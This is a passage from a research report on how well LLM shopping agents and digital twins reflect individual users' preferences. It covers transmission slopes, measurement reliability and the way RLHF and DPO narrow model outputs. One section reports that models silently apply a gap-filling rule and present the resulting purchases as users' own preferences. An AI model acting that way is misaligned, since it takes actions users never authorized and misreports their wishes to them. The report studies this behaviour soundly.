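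Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when preferences don't settle a question. They gave ranked lists or pairwise comparisons to four models released in 2025, then asked questions that this information either did or did not settle. In one version, a person ranks dishes and the model is asked whether that person would prefer sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya. If sushi ranks above the other three dishes and tiramisu below them, the ranking doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show how much more the person likes one dish than another.

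The table gives the share of responses that failed to recognize an open question. The first three rows use lists of 50 items, and the last uses 50 pairwise comparisons among 100 items.

| Open question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two items missing from the ranking | 57% | 30% | 37% | 0% |
| Rank four items, two of them missing from the ranking | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
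| Choose between two bundles that the ranking leaves open | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose between two items that no chain of comparisons connects | 0% | 87% | 20% | 0% |

The bundle result is the most relevant to agents, because purchases usually combine good and bad features. When the ranking settled which bundle was better, the models were nearly always right. When it did not, they almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if that bundle held only one item and the other held more than 20. Depending on the model, 70% to 100% of responses applied this rule without mentioning it, and at most 17% described it as an assumption. Everyday wording made no difference for GPT-5.2, which never identified that the ranking left the meal question open.

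The zeros in the last row overstate how well GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B handled the problem. When there were 150 comparisons and a long chain connected the two items, they found the right answer only 17% and 23% of the time, respectively. Their success on open questions therefore came partly from stopping the search too early.

Warnings had a similar drawback. A general caution against assuming an answer raised GPT-5.2's recognition of open bundle questions from 0% to 80%, but its accuracy on questions that did have an answer fell from 100% to 43%. Newer models may do better. The researchers did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so the origin of the rule is unknown.

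A shared rule for filling gaps can erase differences that the principals never had a chance to express. Suppose two friends rank four concerts in the same order. One values them at $100, $40, $35 and $5, and the other at $60, $55, $50 and $5. Two packages cost the same. One contains the first and last concerts and is worth $105 to the first friend and $65 to the second. The other contains the middle two and is worth $75 to the first friend and $105 to the second. An agent that follows the models' usual rule buys the first package for both, so the second friend gets $40 less value than he would have from the other package.

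He would have little reason to suspect a problem. The package includes his favorite concert and breaks no instruction, and the agent presents it as the one he prefers. If he never compared the packages himself, he has no opinion that would conflict with the agent's. Hosseini and colleagues warn that agents may in this way take actions users have not authorized and present them as the users' own preferences. The purchase also enters his history, and an agent that learns from past choices could later mistake it for a revealed preference.

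## How to measure whether preferences get through

Once researchers have decided which of a principal's preferences an agent should carry, they can measure how much of them reaches the agent's valuations. The simplest method fits a straight line to pairs of valuations, one pair for each principal:

agent's valuation = a + b × principal's valuation + error

Here b is the transmission slope, a is a constant, and the error is what the line doesn't explain. The table adds a fourth ticket buyer, Dan, to Ana, Ben and Chloe, and gives the valuations that three imaginary models might express for all four.

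| | Own valuation | Compressing model | Exaggerating model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $40 | $65 | $10 | $70 |
| Ben | $80 | $75 | $70 | $50 |
| Chloe | $120 | $95 | $130 | $90 |
| Dan | $160 | $125 | $190 | $190 |
| Constant (a) | | $40 | −$50 | $0 |
| Slope (b) | | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Typical error | | $5 | $0 | $30 |

For the compressing model, the buyers' distances from their average of $100 are −60, −20, 20 and 60, and the agents' distances from their average of $90 are −25, −15, 5 and 35. The products of these pairs add up to 4,000, and the squares of the buyers' distances add up to 8,000, so the slope b is 4,000 ÷ 8,000, or 0.5. The constant is 90 − 0.5 × 100, or $40. The line then predicts $60, $80, $100 and $120, and each agent's valuation is $5 away from its predicted value.

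A slope b of 1 preserves the differences between principals, a slope of 0 erases them, and a slope above 1 exaggerates them. When b is 1, the constant a is a uniform shift, but at other slopes it is easy to misread. The compressing model has a constant of +$40, yet its valuations are $10 too low on average. The average shift is a + (b − 1) × the principals' average valuation, and researchers should report it with b.

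The error measures how unreliable the agents are for individuals. The erratic model has a perfect slope and no average shift, but its valuation of the ticket is higher for Ana than for Ben. Repeated runs, analyzed with the variance split described earlier, can show whether its valuation for Ana is consistently wrong or varies by chance.

Many studies report a correlation instead of a slope. The two are linked:

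b = correlation × (spread of agents' valuations ÷ spread of principals' valuations)

where spread means standard deviation. The exaggerating model has a correlation of 1, so correlation alone would make it look perfect. The compressing model's correlation is 0.98, which gives no hint that each extra dollar in a buyer's valuation adds only 50 cents, on average, to the agent's. Spread alone is no better, as Ahn and colleagues showed by shuffling predictions among people.

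### Rankings, choices and losses

Agents often rank options or pick one without stating a price. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of options that the agent puts in the same order as its principal. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so

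agreement = (1 + tau) ÷ 2

An agent that orders options at random agrees on half the pairs and has a tau of 0.

An agent can agree with its principal well above chance even when none of the principal's preferences get through, as Ellis and Huang's agent did when it knew nothing about its principal. Scoring each agent against other people's rankings as well as its own principal's helps detect this. If Ana's agent agrees with Ana on 80% of pairs and with the other buyers on 78%, knowing that it represented Ana added only two percentage points.

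Agreement also doesn't measure how much a mistake costs the buyer. Suppose the three seats from the earlier example, priced at $60, $110 and $190, are worth $75, $150 and $200 to a buyer. After paying, the buyer would gain $15 from the back seat, $40 from the side seat and $10 from the seat near the stage. An agent that ranks the side seat first but swaps the other two gets one of the three pairs wrong. This costs the buyer nothing, because the agent still buys the side seat. An agent that ranks the back seat first and the side seat second also gets one pair wrong, but costs the buyer $25. The loss is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one the agent chose, both net of price. It measures Jensen and Meckling's residual loss in dollars.

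### Accurate on average, wrong for the unusual

Suppose 90 of 100 buyers prefer a seat near the stage, and the other ten have sensitive hearing and prefer the back. The wrong seat costs someone in the majority $10 and someone in the minority $80. Agents that always buy near the stage are right 90% of the time, but their choices don't reflect individual buyers' preferences, and the minority loses $800 in total. Agents that read each buyer's request and get it right 80% of the time in both groups are less accurate, but their mistakes cost $340 in total, including $160 for the minority.

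The same problem occurs in real data. Peng and colleagues scored their digital twins by how close each answer came to the person's own, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.629. The model scored 0.734 with no personal information, 0.746 with demographic facts and 0.748 with a person's answers to more than 500 questions. By this measure, those answers hardly mattered, although they more than doubled the correlation. In the paper's example, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but in the transmission model the slope is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so an average over everyone overstates how well they represent the rest.

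In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open model to predict how people would divide or invest money in five economic games. Its average error was smaller than that of the models they had only prompted, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

Simulated answers can also match a population overall without matching its individual members. Wang, Khoo and Low (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, invent personas and weight their answers to reproduce a survey's published results. This is a sensible way to estimate public opinion, but none of the personas stands for a real person. If one agent shops for Ana and another for Ben, their errors may cancel out in the average, but each person is still represented inaccurately.

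### The human ceiling

Even a perfect agent will not match every recorded answer, because people contradict themselves. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, including 40 about whether they would buy a product at a displayed price. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, checked 600 cases in which people had answered the same purchase question in two waves of the survey, and found that the two answers matched 85% of the time.

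Such inconsistency lowers the slope. Suppose each recorded valuation equals the person's true valuation plus a slip that averages zero and has nothing to do with anything the agent knows. The slips do not change how the agents' valuations move with the true ones, but they add to the variance of the records. The measured slope is therefore

measured slope = true slope × reliability

where reliability has the same meaning as before, applied now to the records instead of the agent's clues. The four buyers' true valuations have a variance of 2,000. If the slips have a variance of 500, the reliability is 2,000 ÷ 2,500, or 0.8, and a perfect agent scores a slope of only 0.8. A measured slope of 0.6 would mean that the agent transmits 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%, of the true differences.

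The ceiling can be much lower than that. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on risk appetite from 579,114 respondents. It estimated a reliability of 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own attitude to risk, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A perfect agent tested against such lottery choices would have a slope of 0.25. Dividing the slope by the reliability corrects for this on average, but also quadruples its uncertainty.

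The correction doesn't apply if the researcher checks the agent against the same figure the agent was given. If Ana mistakenly says $50 when the ticket is worth $40 to her, an obedient agent uses $50, the researcher also records $50, and the slope can reach 1. That test shows whether the agent follows instructions. To find out how well it serves Ana, the researcher has to compare its valuations with an answer she gives on another day, which again limits the slope to less than 1.

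### What digital twins transmit

Unlike most studies of shopping agents, studies of digital twins compare a model's answers with those of the actual person. Each slope in the table is a study's average correlation multiplied by its average relative spread. The slopes are approximate because each is a product of two averages, and none is corrected for people's inconsistency.

| Study and model | Correlation with people's answers | Spread relative to people's | Rough slope |
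|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.12 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 | 0.43 | 99% | 0.43 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Gemma 4 | 0.43 | 88% | 0.38 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Ministral 3 | 0.39 | 107% | 0.41 |
| Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.64 | 87% | 0.56 |

The low figure comes from the largest test of the *Twin-2K-500* participants, by a team that included Toubia. Ahn and colleagues calculated the median spread of 63% from the same data. Newer models did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation from any set-up was 0.23, with GPT-4.1.

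Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions. They gave the models five amounts of information, from 38 demographic facts to all 728 other answers. In the best set-up, more information raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.59. Across all set-ups, the relative spread rose only from 98% to 109%, so twins given little information varied about as much as real people, but their differences often didn't match the real ones. The three models differ in spread but have nearly the same rough slope, and only Gemma's answers clearly vary too little. This counts against the idea that post-trained models always compress differences between people.

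Park and colleagues used longer and more personal material. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys. With both sources, Claude Opus 5.5 matched participants' answers to 72.8% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. Spread was 87% of the human level, up from 70% with demographic facts alone. The correlation of 0.64 in the table covers questions with ordered answers and estimates the correlation between the underlying attitudes, so it may slightly overstate the twins' accuracy relative to the other studies.

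The type of question probably explains much of the difference between these studies. The German panel asked about subjects such as jobs, housing and income, where one answer often helps predict another, whereas Peng and colleagues brought people back for entirely new experiments. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with the same twins and similarly found that the twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which individuals differed from the average.

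The results are also weaker for decisions about money, which are closest to what a purchasing agent does. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the interviews and surveys did not predict people's choices better than demographic facts did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so there were stable differences between people that the model could have predicted.

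Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.4-nano read a person's survey history and predict whether that person would buy each of 20 products at the displayed price. Its predictions matched 57% of answers in one wave and 56% in the other, while people gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time. If purchases and refusals were equally common, and errors were equally likely in both directions, a match rate of 57% would correspond to a slope of 0.14, and 85% to a slope of 0.70.

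Replacing the whole history with seven relevant answers about spending habits and taste for unusual brands, plus rules for using them, raised accuracy to 62–63%. Larger models that read the full history did no better. Part of the failure was therefore in picking out the relevant facts. Such a failure would look like homogenization in the results even if training had not pushed the model to treat people alike.

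### The decisive experiment

All these twins ran on finished models. To find out which stage of training limits transmission, researchers would have to measure b in the same model before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference tuning. The necessary models are public. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents each stage of an openly released model family, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists matched versions of several families with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Coopshift* (2026), on cooperation between language models, has already assembled 21 such versions, covering all three stages in seven families.

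The researchers would cross the three stages with many principals and several amounts of information about each one. They might give the agent no information about its principal, then age and income, then five past purchases, then fifty, and finally the principal's stated limit. For each combination, they would ask the model whether the principal would buy a ticket at prices from $10 to $250 and record the probability it assigns to "yes". The price at which that probability falls below one half is the agent's estimate of the principal's willingness to pay.

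The next table gives illustrative slopes that four explanations might predict. Each cell lists the values for the base, supervised and preference-tuned stages, in that order.

| Explanation | Five past purchases | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning compresses valuations even against instructions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 |
| Preference tuning affects only what the agent has to guess | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
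| Supervised fine-tuning does the compressing | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Agents at every stage guess sensibly from weak clues | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

The column for stated limits is the easiest to interpret. When the agent sees only five purchases, a fall in b could be sensible shrinkage. If principals also lose less money, tuning has made the agent better at guessing their valuations, but if they lose more, it has removed useful information.

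Researchers should invent some of the principals and assign their valuations, so that the true figures are known exactly. The others should be real people who have answered the same questions twice. Inconsistency between their two sets of answers is less of a problem here than in the twin studies, because it lowers the slope by the same factor at every stage and so cannot create a difference between stages.

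The experiment would need about 1,600 principals to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the slope from 0.5 to 0.4. This assumes that the typical error is as large as the spread of the principals' valuations, which makes the standard error of a slope about 1 divided by the square root of the number of principals. The *Twin-2K-500* sample is large enough, and fewer principals would be needed if a model made similar errors about the same person before and after tuning.

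The researchers should record choices as well as stated prices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences elicited by standard tests do not consistently predict how models behave in games. The researchers should also check that the probability of buying falls as the price rises, which is one of the tests that *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) borrows from survey economics.

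### Making the base model a fair comparison

A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so if a prompt gives Ana's $40 limit and asks what to do, the model may continue with a story about her. Its valuations would then bear little relation to hers, so its slope would be low for reasons unrelated to any preference. This confound can hide homogenization. If the base model's slope is 0.6 because it follows instructions poorly, tuning could improve its instruction following and compress its valuations at the same time, leaving the slope unchanged.

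A few-shot prompt reduces the problem by first showing the model several completed examples. The prompt might contain records of other buyers, each giving the buyer's limit, the seat, the price and the decision, followed by a record for Ana that stops just before the decision. Even a base model can then continue the text with a decision for Ana. The prices in the examples could pull the model's valuations toward them, so researchers should use the same examples for every principal and every stage, and repeat the test with other prices. They can also check that the base model can do the task by testing whether its slope is close to 1 when the record states the limit.

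In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) used this approach to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In many of their tasks, the examples came from one person, and the model had to predict that person's next answer. To make the comparison fair, they tested each tuned model with three kinds of prompt and kept the best result. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of ability in the same format, it lowered accuracy in only two of 24, so the tuned models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

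The losses in accuracy were often small. The base Gemma model, given up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, predicted 42.1% of further answers correctly, and the tuned version predicted 40.4%. The tuned model did much worse on a score that penalizes confident mistakes, which suggests that tuning changed its certainty more than its best guess. An agent acts on its best guess, so the drop in accuracy better indicates what a principal would lose. The comparison is between the base model and the finished one, so it includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning.

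Comparing the supervised stage with the preference-tuned stage avoids most of the confound, since both versions can follow instructions. Researchers still have to check the models' ancestry. *Coopshift* notes that the stated parent of SmolLM2's supervised version is not the published base model. A released pair of models can also differ in training prompts and responses, as well as in training method. To isolate the method, researchers could train two copies of one supervised model on the same prompts, preference-tuning one on pairs of responses and giving the other more supervised training on the preferred responses alone. If only the preference-tuned copy's slope fell, and fell further with a smaller β, the preference objective would be the likely cause.

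Two studies come close to this design. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-training made almost every model worse at predicting what people did, and the gap was wider in newer Qwen models. More predictable output cannot be the whole reason, because it would not have made the models' single best guesses less accurate, as post-training did. Adding each participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts made almost no difference to base or tuned models. Because so little individual information got through at either stage, the experiment could not show whether post-training reduced it.

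*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) separates the training stages. It fits a model of risky choice to successive versions of Olmo 3 and finds no systematic change from preference tuning or the reinforcement learning that follows it. Supervised fine-tuning may account for most of the divergence between the conversational and reasoning versions. The fitted values describe each version as a single decision-maker with no principal, so they reflect its default valuation and do not measure b.

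## Why preference tuning narrows outputs, and by how much

Narrowing of outputs is the best understood of the claim's four steps. Part of it follows from the objective that RLHF and DPO share, which trades reward against distance from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

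Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

The left-hand sum is the average reward, and the right-hand sum is the KL divergence from the starting model. To find the best π, multiply each starting probability by exp(r(y) ÷ β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Written in terms of π\*, the objective becomes

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*)

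β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

Suppose a prompt asks for a good concert seat and there are only two possible answers, A (near the stage) and B (at the side). Dividing π\*(A) by π\*(B) removes Z:

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

The reward model learns scores whose gap reflects how annotators split. If 60% of them prefer A to B, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is 60/40, or 1.5. Dividing the gap by a β of 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power, making it about 58. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the tuned model gives A about 58 times for every B, or 98% of the time.

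In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, in general, an answer's probability after tuning is proportional to its probability before tuning times p^(1/β), where p is the share of annotators who prefer it. They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the tuned model would give answer A, assuming even odds before tuning.

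| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only a β of 1 reproduces the annotators' split. At 0.01, a 51–49 split produces near-unanimity, even though a new group of annotators might reverse the split. These figures describe the optimum, which training that stops early will not reach.

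*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because any answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This is true, but that probability can be too small to make much practical difference. With an 80–20 split and a β of 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million responses.

### A lopsided start

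The starting model can also distort the result, because a strong penalty preserves whatever that model favored. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose β is 1 and 60% of annotators prefer A, but the starting model gives B nine times as often as A. The tuned odds of A are 1.5 ÷ 9, so the model gives A only 14% of the time. A weak penalty exaggerates the annotators' majority instead. With a β of 0.1, the odds are 58 ÷ 9, and A appears 87% of the time.

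Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. Their theory predicts this when the starting model almost never gives one of the answers. To see how common this is, they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting probabilities within a pair were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. Response length may partly explain the extreme values. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses.

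Researchers disagree about whether the reward or the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to reward maximization and regard the penalty as merely opposing it. The formula supports Sinha and colleagues on the direction, since raising β always moves the odds back toward the starting odds. But Slocum and colleagues also have a point, because the penalty rewards both variety and closeness to the starting model, and a single weight, β, controls both. A developer who wants more variety must therefore accept more of the starting model's habits, unless they change the training objective to separate the two.

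Sinha and colleagues also argue that, without a penalty, training widens the gap between two equally good answers. Suppose A and B earn equal rewards and the model sometimes gives a worse answer, C. If the model tries A slightly more often than B, training reinforces A more often, which makes A more common still. At the optimum of the penalized objective, however, A and B would keep their starting ratio.

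### Who disagrees, and what they find familiar

A 60–40 split can arise when all 100 annotators find the two seats nearly equal and each would choose A 60% of the time. It can also arise when 60 of them always want A and 40 always want B. If each annotator judges the pair once, the comparisons look the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap and the tuned model recommends A 98% of the time. The nearly indifferent annotators lose almost nothing, but the 40 who always want B nearly always get the wrong seat.

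Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons. In the second case, this user mildly prefers A, although no real annotator does, and tuning turns that mild preference into a strong one.

Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, the public preference dataset they trained on, and say that much of it is probably random error. If annotators disagree only because of occasional errors, amplifying the majority removes those errors, as a vote would. But pooled comparisons don't show which disagreements are errors and which are differences in taste.

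Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended queries, with 25 people judging each item, and compared the average judgments with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The scores matched the averages less well where people disagreed and where they rated the responses as similarly good. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because similarly rated responses leave less variation for any score to predict. But a reward model that scores equally good answers differently is still a problem, because tuning amplifies the difference.

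Annotators' taste for familiar text is another source of narrowing. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this typicality bias by adding a term to the reward:

reward = true usefulness + α × log π₀(y)

A positive α means that annotators give extra credit to text that is more probable under the starting model. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset that raters had judged equally correct, and tested whether the more probable response in each pair was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an α of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

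Putting this reward into the formula for π\* raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally useful answers, the most common one therefore becomes even more common relative to the others. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the power is 6.7, and an answer that was twice as common as another becomes about 104 times as common. This figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, because the estimates of α use average probability per token and a helpfulness scale, and neither may match the units of a real training run.

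Typicality bias would narrow outputs even if annotators agreed completely. It may not affect valuations, because a model can recommend either seat in equally familiar language, but it would if one recommendation, such as "choose the middle option", were itself the conventional thing to write.

### How badly can pooling serve people?

The two-answer formula gives the majority's choice, which may not do the most good. Suppose 60 people would gain $5 each from seat A and nothing from B, while the other 40 would gain $50 each from B and nothing from A. Giving everyone A produces $300 of benefit, and giving everyone B produces $2,000. If everyone reliably picks the seat they like better, 60% of comparisons favor A. The tuned model then recommends A 98% of the time, for an average total benefit of about $329.

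Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss as distortion, the average benefit under the best possible policy divided by the average benefit under the policy that training produces. In the example, distortion is 2,000 ÷ 329, or about 6. They ask how large distortion can get when every user has different tastes.

The paper's answer depends on how reliably people choose the option they like better, a quantity this report calls sharpness, or s. The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. On a scale where the best option is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, someone with an s of 5 picks the best over the worst 99.3% of the time. Someone with a lower s reveals more about how strongly they feel, because they often waver over small differences and rarely over large ones. As s rises, this wavering disappears, along with the information it carried about the strength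 of their preferences.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, any training method will produce a distortion of about s/2 for some populations. For an s of 5, the exact bound is 2.5, so users in those populations get about 40% of the benefit they could have had. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s without a KL constraint. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially in s, and it has no limit if the pairs shown to annotators are chosen in certain ways. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no alternative would beat in pairwise votes, keeps distortion near s/2 in all these cases.

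*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab from the original team, reaches a more favorable conclusion about RLHF. It studies RLHF with rewards clipped to a limited range, and attributes the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the responses annotators compared and those the starting model would write. When the two match, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses, but those who reuse other people's preference data may have a large mismatch.

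Both papers study worst cases, and neither estimates what users lose in practice. They also compare RLHF only with the best single policy for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half the users value only one response and half value only the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike delivers half the benefit of a policy tailored to each user's type. It still has a perfect distortion of 1, because no other single policy does better. A policy can therefore have low distortion even if it erases all differences between the people it represents.

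Brodkey and colleagues also trained a policy that accounts for a user's groups, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix of recommendations. However, they prove that no method can improve on the earlier worst-case bound if group membership is unrelated to taste.

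### When the prompt describes the principal

The formula for π\* applies to each prompt separately, which limits what it can show about agents. "Find a seat for someone who hates crowds" and "find a seat for someone who wants to see the singer's face" are different prompts. If 90% of annotators prefer the side seat for the first prompt and 90% prefer the stage seat for the second, tuning at a β of 0.1 makes the right answer nearly certain in each case. Each agent's answers then vary less from run to run, but the two agents differ from each other more reliably than before, so the narrowing would improve transmission in this case.

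Tuning homogenizes agents that know their principals only if the reward gives the principal too little weight. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the stage seat when the prompt doesn't describe the buyer. If the prompt says the buyer is careful with money, that might fall only to 55%, because some annotators judge by their own tastes or barely notice the description. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the tuned model still recommends the stage seat 88% of the time. If the share fell to 45%, the model would recommend it only 12% of the time. That ten-point difference reverses the usual recommendation for careful buyers. When the penalty is weak, a reward that slightly underweights the buyer's description can therefore make the model recommend the pooled preference most of the time, unless the description changes which seat most annotators prefer.

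Prices behave a little differently because there are many possible answers. Suppose the reward is highest when the agent states a price halfway between the buyer's valuation and a conventional figure of $80, and falls with the square of the distance from that point. If the starting model finds all prices equally likely, the tuned model's average will be $60 for Ana, whose valuation is $40, and $100 for Chloe, whose valuation is $120. The transmission slope is 0.5, the weight the reward gives to the buyer's valuation. Lowering β reduces the scatter around Ana's $60 average but doesn't move the average toward $40. Studies that measure only variety across runs would detect the reduced scatter but miss the compression of differences between buyers.

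Whether real rewards give principals enough weight is an empirical question. The reward model takes in the prompt, so it can in principle learn that a good answer depends on the person described. For that to happen, annotators have to judge responses by that person's needs, and the training prompts have to include such descriptions often enough.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model that failed to adapt to its users even though it could question them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to ask people about their preferences before helping them with a problem. When given eight invented users, including an engineer who wanted technical depth and an artist who wanted analogies, it asked all eight the same three questions in the same order. Starting with the same question was reasonable, since the model knew nothing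 about the users yet, but it could have based later questions on earlier answers. Instead, it had learned one sequence that worked acceptably on average. This is evidence that optimizing an average can produce such behavior, but it doesn't show that RLHF usually does, because the training was not standard preference tuning.

### How much variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both when the prompt was the same and when the prompts differed. The effect across prompts is more relevant to agents, because requests from two principals are different prompts.

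*Artificial Hivemind* covered more models and reported high average similarity both within and between them. To see how far the models overlapped, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses to each query, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if responses didn't depend on the model, the 50 would have come from about 22. The models' answers therefore overlap considerably but are far from interchangeable.

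Whether that is narrow by human standards is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might also favor it heavily. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The cause is also unknown, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, alignment or contamination by other models' outputs.

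Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used human data and five matched pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had undergone RLHF or a similar process using AI feedback, and the other had not. They simulated groups of people by making the output more random or by adding descriptions of a person's race, gender, age, home town and job.

In one task, each of 150 simulated people twice named the color they associated with each of 199 words. The researchers compared how much one person's two answers differed with how much different people's answers differed. If the two amounts are equal, the group varies no more than one person answering repeatedly. A similar comparison matters for agents, between variation across repeated runs for one principal and variation across principals. In a second task, the simulated people judged which of two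 animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a statistical model estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each. Among real people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

No model matched human diversity on these tasks, and the aligned versions were generally less diverse than their unaligned counterparts. Because models without preference tuning also fell short, tuning can explain only part of the gap. The pairs vary in how well they isolate the effect of preference tuning. Tulu-DPO is Tulu with preference tuning added, but Llama-Chat is compared with a base model, so that difference also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The personas were random and had no true color associations, so the study measures how much simulated people differ but can't show whether those differences are accurate.

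### Which stage is responsible

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summarizing, coding, story writing and questions about contested values. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt, and the main measure was how much the answers differed in meaning, as judged by a separate language model.

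The versions belong to three lines. Think models reason at length before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
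|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

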